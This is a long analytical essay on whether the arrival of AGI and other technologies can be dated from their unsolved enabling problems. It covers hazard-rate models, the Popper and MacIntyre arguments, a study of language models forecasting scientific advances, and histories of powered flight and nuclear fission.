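# Whether the Arrival Date of a Technology Can Be Inferred from Its Unsolved Problems

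## What it means to date an unsolved problem

People who forecast technology often start from what researchers cannot yet do. An enabling problem is a scientific or engineering problem that someone must solve before a technology or capability can exist. A timeline claim is a public statement that a capability will arrive by, around or not before a certain date. Many timeline claims about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the argument that a capability is decades away because nobody knows how to solve one of its enabling problems.

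Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems the way a human does and as competently. It lists six problems that must be solved first: hierarchical planning, continual learning (the ability to keep learning lasting skills after the initial training), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. For Bouchard, the time until AGI is the time it takes to solve them all. Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, but declines to choose between 30 years and 120. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the same forum, goes a little further, saying the missing discoveries "could easily take many decades".

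The argument can also be reversed to say that a capability is close because only X is left. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people have traditionally understood it. Marcus replied in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem* with a list of known problems, some decades old, none with a principled solution. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Yet DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome, according to the French news site 24matins in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Serious people thus consider unsolved problems compatible with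 both a long wait and a very short one, so an estimate of the number of years has to rest on something besides the fact that problems remain unsolved.

### Four questions behind one date

An estimate of when a technology will arrive depends on the answers to four questions: whether the technology is possible, which problems stand in the way, when people will solve each one, and how long the technology will then take to come into use.

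It is sometimes easier to show that a technology is possible than to predict when it will arrive. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, treats the human brain as proof that a physical system can perform any cognitive task humans perform. This does not establish when AI will be able to do the same. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also uses this example to argue against sceptics that people who don't know when a technology will arrive can't conclude that it is far off.

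To list the remaining problems, a forecaster needs some understanding of the finished technology. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each is to obtain, and that this insight is unlikely to come before the puzzle is complete. On this view, "I don't see how to do it" describes the speaker's knowledge, which feels the same whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty. The objection also applies to a confident claim that "only X is left".

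Erdil estimates the chance that one unsolved problem, finding a good enough learning algorithm for human-level AI, will be solved by 2030. He names four conditions that together should suffice for human-level AI on a task: enough computation to run the system, enough to train it, as much training data as a human sees, and a good enough learning algorithm. By early 2025 developers had met all but the last on most tasks. Erdil measures the search for the algorithm in computing operations. Humanity had so far used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30, while evolution, which did find such an algorithm, cannot have used more than about 10^45. If the search is equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten in between, and the total humanity has used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen or more remaining factors, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halves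 this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but adds that the true figure is probably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends on the even spread across factors of ten, which is a guess, but Erdil states it openly, so readers can substitute their own.

The delay between invention and use can be longer than the delay before invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies. Some forecasts include this lag and some leave it out. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*,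 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be running at scale by 2043. They assign 60% to inventing the algorithms and 40% to inventing a fast way to train them, which together give 24%. The other eight factors, which cover cheap computation, robots, chip factories, regulation, war and other possible disruptions, lower this to 0.4%. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that researchers will solve the open problems in AI by 2043.

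### Forecasts as distributions

Since nobody knows the date, a forecast is best stated as a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible period and may reserve some for "never". For his central estimate in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. When people quote a single year from a forecast, it is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the community's date for the first "truly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later.

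A median alone doesn't show how probability is spread across dates. Two forecasters can both give 2040 as their median while one puts a 5% chance on arrival before 2030 and the other 30%. For someone who has to prepare, that difference may matter more than the shared median.

A distribution is also hard to prove wrong. A single arrival cannot refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance, but it does count as evidence. If a rival forecaster gave 50%, the arrival multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by five. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If a rival had given 50%, this result would multiply the odds in the rival's favour by nearly 22. Testing a forecaster properly requires many forecasts. If a forecaster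 gives a hundred events a 10% chance each, about ten should occur, and if forty do, the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

To judge a forecaster, we must count the events that did not happen as well as those that did. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance, and ten occur. The forecasts were well calibrated, but a historian who collects only those ten events will think the forecaster was wrong every time. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we remember or record are not typical of all cases. Yudkowsky's essay relies on famous remarks by inventors who thought success was far off shortly before they achieved it. It also acknowledges that people said "decades" when it was in fact decades, and that nobody retells those stories. The famous remarks therefore show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often.

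### The hazard rate

The simplest way to build a distribution for one problem uses its hazard rate, written λ: the chance per year that a problem still open is solved in that year. If the rate stays constant, the problem survives each year with the same probability, and multiplying these survival chances together gives

P(solved within T years) = 1 − e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. The median wait is 0.693/λ. A problem with a five-year median has a rate of about 0.139, which works out at a 13% chance in any single year, 50% within five years, 75% within ten and 94% within twenty. The average wait is 7.2 years, longer than the median, because a few very long waits pull it up.

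If the rate is constant, the expected wait stays the same no matter how long one has already waited. A reader's comment under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a one comes up expects to need twenty rolls, and after any number of failures still expects to need twenty more, even if the next roll will be a one. Similarly, a forecaster who has said "about five years" for ten years running may have been reasonable each time.

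In practice, hazard rates change over time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who does not know whether a problem is easy or hard, nor which approaches are valid. Failure can mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the solver grows more pessimistic about the difficulty as time passes without success. For example, if a problem is equally likely to have a rate of 0.30 or 0.03 per year, the expected rate starts at 0.165. After ten years without a solution, the expected rate falls to 0.047 because the problem is now unlikely to be the easy kind.

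Past failure is weaker evidence against future success when success always seemed unlikely. Davidson treats every year since 1956 as a trial with an unknown chance of producing AGI. In one of his main settings, that chance starts at 1 in 300, and more than sixty years of failure lower it only to about 1 in 365. This gives a 4% chance that AGI arrives between 2020 and 2036. The result depends mostly on the starting figure, and Davidson acknowledges that choosing it takes subjective judgment.

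Rates can also rise when each advance helps with the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a process in which every new idea multiplies the rate of further ideas by a constant factor. The uncertainty in years then shrinks as the end approaches, but not as a fraction of the time remaining. Anyone who needs a fixed period to prepare has to begin while the expected wait is still comfortably longer than that period. Which pattern fits a problem depends partly on whether it needs more of a known kind of work, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala call grind, or a new idea, which they call insight.

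### Three problems, each with a five-year median

Suppose a technology has three enabling problems, each with a constant hazard rate and a five-year median. How far away the technology is depends on how the problems relate, so we can't simply assume that it is five years away, or fifteen by adding the medians.

| Relation between the problems | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median |
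|---|---|---|---|
| One advance solves all three | 50% | 75% | 5 years |
| Separate teams work in parallel, independently | 12.5% | 42% | 11.4 years |
| Each can start only after the one before | 3% | 16% | 19.3 years |

If the three problems are worked on in parallel, the chance that all are solved within five years is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The median time to solve the last one is the T at which (1 − e^(−λT))³ equals one half, about 11.4 years. If the problems must be solved one after another, the total time is the sum of the three waits, and the chance of finishing within T years is 1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT + (λT)²/2). This reaches one half at 19.3 years. The median total is longer than fifteen years, the sum of the three medians, because a wait can exceed its median by far more than it can fall short of it.

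So the estimated wait for three equally hard problems can vary almost fourfold. Two people can agree on how hard each problem is and still give dates fourteen years apart, because one expects a single solution to all three and the other expects them to be solved one after another.

Several problems sometimes share a solution. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming, image generation and mathematics, all of which arrived within a decade through larger systems and better algorithms. A forecaster who in 2016 had treated these as separate problems, to be solved one after another, would have predicted far too late a date. Davidson's model with several requirements assumes that they are independent, so a forecaster who sees two of them met easily has no reason to revise the estimate for a third.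 He calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, but notes that it would matter even if only two of the requirements were roughly independent.

Alternative approaches to a single problem, by contrast, shorten the expected wait. If any one success is enough, the hazard rates add, which *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proves for parallel searches by AI systems. Three independent approaches, each with a median of five years, have a joint median of one year and eight months. Wu's model is a reason for some caution, because if the problem itself is hard, every approach is slow and the gain is smaller.

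The same issue lies behind a dispute about multiplying probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it can go wrong by ignoring parallel paths, or by using each step's probability in isolation instead of its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, but they believe they avoided both errors. Yudkowsky calls the pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump six hurdles to the Republican nomination at 50% each, or about 2% overall. After Trump cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave 74%. The factors that helped Trump clear the early hurdles were likely to help with the later ones. Jeff Kaufman, whose own staged estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, answered that his probabilities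 were already conditional, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in a tournament used the method all the time.

Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method, and Yudkowsky about how easily people misuse it. The top row of the table is also a product of three probabilities, 50% for the first problem and 100% for each of the other two, because the advance that solves one solves the others. Someone who writes 50% three times gets 12.5% and has assumed the problems are independent, perhaps without noticing. Forecasters can also err in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten routes to a technology, each with a modest-sounding 20% chance of success, make arrival 89% likely if they are independent, and much less likely if they share an obstacle.

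These estimates assume that the list of three problems is correct. If it omits a fourth problem of the same difficulty, the forecast is too early. The true median is then 13.3 years rather than the predicted 11.4 in the parallel case, and 26.5 rather than 19.3 in the serial case. If one of the three problems turns out to be unnecessary, the forecast is too late, and the true medians fall to 8.9 and 12.1 years. An omission causes no error only when the advance that solves the listed problems also solves the missing one.

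## The argument that discoveries cannot be predicted

A forecaster who assigns a hazard rate to an unsolved problem assumes that people can estimate the chance of a discovery before anyone makes it. Some philosophers deny this because they think predicting a discovery would require already having made it.

Karl Popper gave the argument its best-known form in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from laws or trends. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough 2021) breaks the argument into five steps. First, the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Second, no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Third, nobody can therefore predict the course of history. Fourth, a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics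 is therefore impossible. Fifth, historicism fails because it needs such a theory. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the farming knowledge of his day. He was proved wrong by later advances in food production that he could not have foreseen.

The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes Popper's summary of a more formal argument, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It could work out what it will conclude only by doing the work, and it would then already have the result. It may still be possible to estimate when a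 result will arrive. A program that tests a million numbers cannot report the result before it has finished, but its programmer can tell from its speed when it will finish.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now. That does not show how much of it there will be, or rule out correctly predicting some of what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The remark is true but gives no information about the exam. The article still calls it a good bet that unforeseen knowledge will shape the next century, and denies only that logic proves it.

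Popper himself limited the conclusion. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

### The invention of the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre takes up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) to support his claim that the social sciences cannot find laws like those of physics. He borrows an example from Popper in which someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The speaker has invented the wheel by describing it, so its invention can no longer be predicted.

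One objection is that Jules Verne predicted flying machines. MacIntyre answers that the argument covers only radically new concepts, and anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two. By the same test, people can predict AGI, since "a machine that thinks as well as a person" also combines familiar concepts. At most, the argument applies to the ideas someone would need to build such a machine.

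MacIntyre adds an argument from logic. He imagines a program that identifies which mathematical statements, among those not yet proved or disproved, someone will prove within ten years. He argues that the program would need a method for telling provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such method exists for arithmetic. But Church's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every statement. MacIntyre's program has to find only some of the provable ones, which is easy. A computer finds a provable statement that nobody has proved when it multiplies two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The theorem also does not affect a forecaster who gives a conjecture a 30% chance of being proved within ten years, because that forecaster does not claim to decide whether the conjecture is provable.

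### From the content of a discovery to its date

Someone may be able to estimate when a discovery will come even if nobody can predict what it will consist of. People can describe an invention by how it works or by what it does. Predicting the wheel as a disc turning on an axle would have meant inventing it, but a Stone Age forecaster could have predicted a way for two people to move a load that then took ten people. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

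MacIntyre relies on a similar distinction elsewhere in the book. A chess player whose twin always makes the same moves can predict "I will make the move my brother made yesterday" without being able to predict "I will move the knight". In the same way, "someone will find a cure for Alzheimer's disease" refers to a future discovery without stating any of its content.

A forecaster can estimate when such a discovery will come by counting how often people have solved similar problems. Suppose mathematicians list a hundred conjectures of similar standing, and twenty years later they have solved thirty. If the hazard rate is constant, it is −ln(0.7)/20, or about 1.8% a year. Each of the remaining seventy then has a 16% chance of being solved in the next ten years. The calculation doesn't require knowing how any of the proofs go. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights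 and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make the related point that people can sometimes extrapolate trends successfully without understanding their causes. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Even MacIntyre accepts that scholars can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period, and cites statistical work going back to Francis Galton.

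The reply has limits. Estimating a rate requires similar past cases, and nobody in 1890 could have looked up a rate for quantum mechanics, because nobody had the concept. At most, a physicist could have estimated how often some upheaval occurs in physics. Rates also change when people learn something new, which is how Malthus went wrong. A forecaster who extends the past rate of mathematical proofs can go wrong in the same way if someone finds a better method of proof.

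Popper's argument, so far as it holds, is a good reason to spread a forecast over a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. It counts against "not before 2060" as much as against "by 2030", because someone who is sure that an idea will take decades is also predicting the growth of knowledge.

### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch applies Popper's philosophy to AI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. By AGI he means a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. He argues that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. Yet he saw no progress towards it in sixty years, and thought that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan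 Turing would have been. He thinks the obstacle is philosophical, because researchers cannot begin to specify what an AGI has to do unless they understand that, as Popper held, people learn by making conjectures and criticising them.

Deutsch mocks the field for repeatedly predicting an early breakthrough, but he does not conclude that AGI is far off. He argues that because humans have general intelligence and chimpanzees do not, the information needed to produce it must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea" is missing. This is little help in estimating the date, because a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, guessing a random twenty-character password could take longer than the age of the universe. Armstrong and colleagues class Deutsch's thesis as a statement about the field as a whole, separate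 from predictions that give dates.

Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is imminent. Deutsch also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right, a forecaster cannot use better results on tests of AI to estimate when AGI will come, and the main evidence left is the number of years people have searched without success. Someone who expects AGI to come from improving existing systems can extrapolate from their results instead. Deutsch's claim is hard to test in advance, because he can count each new ability of an AI system as progress in AI alone.

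### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, cite Deutsch as someone who thinks AI will need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. They contrast this with grind, meaning hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers often estimate well how long a project will take, if they are not directly involved in it. Predicted release dates for video games, which take a lot of creative work, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Moore's law is their extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out into steady growth.

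Their example of a problem that needs insight, and whose solution nobody can date, is the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. They ask how anyone would even begin to estimate when it will be proved, and say that mathematicians seldom try because they know how hard insight is to predict. If AI needs insights, its arrival is even harder to predict, because nobody can state which insights it lacks, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is clearly stated and only the proof is missing.

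Armstrong and Sotala do allow that the age of the hypothesis hints that a proof was probably not about to appear, though any estimate would need much larger error bars than a prediction of grind. A simple rule for estimating their size assumes that 2012 was equally likely to fall at any point in the period the problem would stay open. After t years without a proof, the chance of one within the next T years is then T/(t + T). With t = 153, this gives a 50% chance by 2165 and an 8% chance by 2026, the year AI proved the hypothesis. One 8% event does not refute the rule, but the rule did not account for new ways of finding proofs.

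Armstrong and Sotala use the distinction to criticise a common kind of forecast, which they call "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster estimates when computers will match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, and expects AI to arrive then. This treats AI as pure grind, so it works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and forecasters often skip that step. They think one of the few forecasts with a convincing argument for it is about whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

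People who say that an insight is needed should also explain why more work and money on existing methods would not be enough. The abilities missing from Andrew Ng's 2016 table, for example, did not each need a separate breakthrough. Armstrong and Sotala note that the wait for AI would be easier to bound if any one of several insights could lead to it, but they want good grounds for assuming this.

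### When a search method replaces a new idea

A problem that once required insight can later require only routine work. Archimedes needed an ingenious argument to calculate the area of a segment of a parabola. After Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, students could calculate such areas with a standard procedure. Developing calculus took insight, but people could then use it to solve many other problems.

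A general search method could do the same if candidate solutions are easy to check. This suits mathematics well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of success and a laboratory makes n attempts a year. The hazard rate is then about np. If p is one in a million and the laboratory makes 100,000 attempts a year, the rate is 0.1 per year and the median wait is about seven years. With ten times as many attempts, the median wait is about eight months. The date therefore depends largely on the budget, as it does with grind.

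Nobody knows the probability of success, p, in advance. If the method cannot produce the kind of idea the problem needs, p is zero and no budget will help. A forecaster can estimate p only from the method's results on similar problems, and there are no results until the method exists. Inventing the method still depends at least partly on insight. Someone in 2012 trying to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved would have needed to forecast when AI could search for proofs, more than which ideas the proof would use.

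Erdil's estimate measures the search for a learning algorithm in computing operations, which makes finding an insight that no one has yet stated look more like routine work. But checking a candidate algorithm is much harder than checking a proof, because researchers may have to train a large system to find out what the algorithm can do, and their tests cover only some of the abilities that matter.

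### Language models as forecasters of science

Researchers can use language models to test whether knowing a lot of science helps predict its advances, because each model's training data ends at a known date, its knowledge cutoff. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. They took events in the natural sciences from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and events in AI from prominent papers and benchmark leaderboards. They turned these into 17,429 questions, a test suite called CUSP, and put the questions to six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Their main results cover events after each model's knowledge cutoff.

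The models did best at choosing which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 came within six months of the true date in 22.5% of cases. One question concerned a type of compound that strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects. This result came out in December 2025, but GPT-5.4 had rated it unlikely by then and predicted November 2029.

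Models that were better at predicting the method were not necessarily better at predicting the date. LLaMA 3.3 was the worst of the six at choosing the approach but the best at timing, though it may simply tend to name nearby dates. The models were also much better at recognising an approach than at devising one. GPT-5.4's own proposed solutions averaged about 5 out of 10, and Wu and colleagues found them only weakly aligned with the methods that had succeeded. This fits MacIntyre's point, since a model can pick the right idea from a list without having to come up with it.

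The feasibility scores are poor evidence that science is unpredictable. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on events from before its cutoff, which its training data could have covered. Many of the questions alter a detail of a published claim, so a model can get the detail wrong even if it predicts the field's direction well. For the pain-relief compounds, GPT-5.4 rejected the true claim and accepted an altered one.

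The models' late dates are hard to interpret because the researchers asked only about advances that had already happened. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred problems a constant hazard rate and a median time to solution of five years. About 24 will be solved within two years. Someone who checks only those 24 will find every median at least three years too late, even though the forecasts were correct. The models may well be too conservative, but we can't tell by how much from these errors. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the events beats all six models, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

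The models predicted the timing of advances better in AI than in chemistry, physics, biology or medicine. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, they averaged 0.48 for AI and between 0.20 and 0.29 for the other fields. Some of the AI events are new high scores on benchmarks, where progress is often fairly steady, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between advances that come from sustained work and those that depend on a new insight.

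The results are weak evidence of how well people forecast. When Wu and colleagues gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, the people judged feasibility correctly 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. They also scored higher on timing, at 0.65 against 0.54, which would correspond to typical errors of about four and six months. But many of the events had already happened when the people answered. They were supposed to skip any they recognised, but some familiarity may have remained. GPT-4o also gave the latest dates of the six models in the main test, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The results also concern only specific advances within about two years, and dating a single invention that may be decades away is a different task.

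A better test of people or models would collect forecasts before the outcome is known, and later count the advances that failed to arrive. Wu and colleagues have started a set of such questions for models. One was when AI agents would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well they operate a computer. Agents reached that score in May 2026, and every model had predicted a later date. However, the first questions to resolve will always be those about events that happened early.

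## Flight, nuclear fission and fusion power

The aeroplane and the nuclear reactor each arrived within four years of a leading inventor doubting that it would. Physicists began working on fusion power soon afterwards, many of them confident of success, but seventy-five years later nobody has built a fusion power plant. In each case, well-informed people made forecasts while the main problems were still unsolved, so we can ask what they knew at the time and which findings changed their minds.

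### Flight

A powered aeroplane needs wings that produce enough lift, an engine and propellers that produce enough thrust for their weight, and a way for the pilot to keep the machine balanced. According to American Heritage's *The First To Fly*, earlier experimenters had made progress on lift and power, but not on balance. Otto Lilienthal, a German who made some two thousand glides and steered by shifting his weight, died in 1896 after a gust threw his glider out of control. In 1899 Wilbur and Orville Wright thought of twisting the wings so that the lower side would lift more than the higher one, and this worked on a kite. In September 1900 Wilbur wrote to his father that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved".

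The brothers then found that lift was less well understood than they had thought. According to published figures, their 1900 glider should have carried a man in a wind of 17 to 21 miles an hour, but it needed about 25. Their larger 1901 glider, whose wings had the curve Lilienthal recommended, nosed into the sand on its first trials. Flatter wings helped, but twisting them sometimes lowered the side it should have raised. An error in a standard coefficient explained much of the missing lift. Lift is proportional to this coefficient and to the square of the wind speed. Engineers commonly used 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033, so a glider needs a wind about 23% stronger than the old figure implies. With that correction alone, the predicted range of 17 to 21 miles an hour becomes 21 to 26.

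The brothers went home in August 1901 knowing they could not trust the published data, so a problem they had counted as solved was open again. Aviation Quotations reproduces a speech of 5 November 1908 in which Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Some later accounts, including If Anyone Builds It, give the figure as a thousand years. The fifty-year figure is better supported because it comes from Wilbur himself, though he was recalling a private remark seven years later, in front of an audience, and may have embellished it.

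Within three months the outlook had changed. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel in their workshop and tested more than a hundred miniature wings in about a month. The glider they designed from the results flew over 600 feet in 1902, and a movable tail fixed most of its remaining balance problems. When engine makers could not supply a light enough motor, the brothers and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one themselves. It ran successfully by May 1903 and produced about twelve horsepower, though they had planned on only eight. They had expected propellers to be easy, but they found no usable theory and had to work out their own, treating a propeller as a rotating wing. On 14 December their first attempt ended after a hop of about sixty feet, and they telegraphed their father, "Success assured keep quiet". Three days later they flew four times, the longest flight covering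 852 feet.

Wilbur's forecast about the motor was good, and so was the telegram, but the fifty-year forecast was bad. He made it just after learning that the lift data were wrong, before he had thought of a way to replace them. The lift problem does not fit neatly into Armstrong and Sotala's categories of grind and insight. They might call the motor grind and the rest insight, but once the brothers had a wind tunnel, solving the lift problem took weeks of patient measurement. In August 1901, Wilbur could not see how quickly someone could do that work.

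In a later letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He pointed out that three enthusiasts in France had predicted two years earlier that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. That prediction was wrong, but whether Wilbur's was right depends on what counts as a solution. Henri Farman flew a full circle near Paris in January 1908, but his machine had very poor sideways control, and French builders improved theirs after watching Wilbur fly that August.

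### The wrong missing piece

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb gave a more careful argument that flight was far off. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A small model may therefore fly when a large copy cannot, and Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought someone would have to discover "some new metal or some new force" before a machine could carry a man.

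The geometry is correct, but it applies only to copies of a single design. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb reports Alexander Graham Bell's reply that a builder can change the design as the machine grows, and calls this reply "quite true". Newcomb's mistake was to ask for a new material, a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Wrights built a light structure without one by stretching cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings against each other with struts and wire. The wings had an area of about 50 square metres, an eighth of Newcomb's sheet, and the whole machine weighed 605 pounds.

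Newcomb also argued from a base rate. He held that people almost never solve a problem their predecessors failed to solve unless they discover "some agency of which they have had no conception". This rule is reasonable for a problem as old as flight, and it may even be true of flight, since the petrol engine was such an agency for anyone who had tried to fly in 1800. But the engine already existed when Newcomb wrote, so the rule gave him no reason to expect a further wait.

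Newcomb's tone hardened with time. In the magazine version of October 1903, quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the book, which draws on that article and appeared more than two years after the Wrights flew, he called this "not impossible". He also wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry men "long distances through the air", and that the demonstration of this was as complete as any in physics. The Wrights' 852-foot flight was too short to contradict him, but Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York in 1911 did. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* begins by recalling Newcomb's sentence.

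The best-known forecast is the weakest evidence. On 9 October 1903, two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The editorial reached this figure by comparing engineers with natural selection, which it supposed might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for flight. It was a joke at Langley's expense by someone with no part in the work, so it is very little evidence of how well engineers could judge their own field.

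### Fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". He was judging from experiments in his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method, which has never become a power source.

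Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and began looking for a way round the obstacle. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing of any element that would do this, and spent some of the following years looking for one. On 21 December 1938, after disappointing experiments with indium, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, and suggested withdrawing it.

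That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus splits in two and releases a great deal of energy. Szilard, who had worked hardest to find a chain reaction, had given up on it about four weeks before he learned in January of the discovery that made it possible. He then cancelled his letter. The discovery could have come sooner. Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and must have split it, but he mistook the products for new, heavier elements.

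In early 1939 nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called this a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, answered ten per cent. By March, experiments in New York and Paris had settled the question by showing that each fission releases about two neutrons or more. Fermi and Szilard both worked on the experiments in New York.

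From then on the physicists had a number to improve, called k, which is the average number of new fissions caused by the neutrons from each fission. A chain reaction keeps going only if k is at least 1. Most uranium atoms absorb neutrons without splitting, and so do impurities in the graphite that slows the neutrons down, so k could easily fall below 1. Fermi's first test arrangement of uranium and graphite, in September 1941, gave a k of about 0.87. Purer materials and a better layout raised it above 1 in the summer of 1942. Fermi then predicted roughly which layer of graphite would allow a full-sized pile in Chicago to sustain a reaction, and on 2 December 1942 the pile did so close to that layer.

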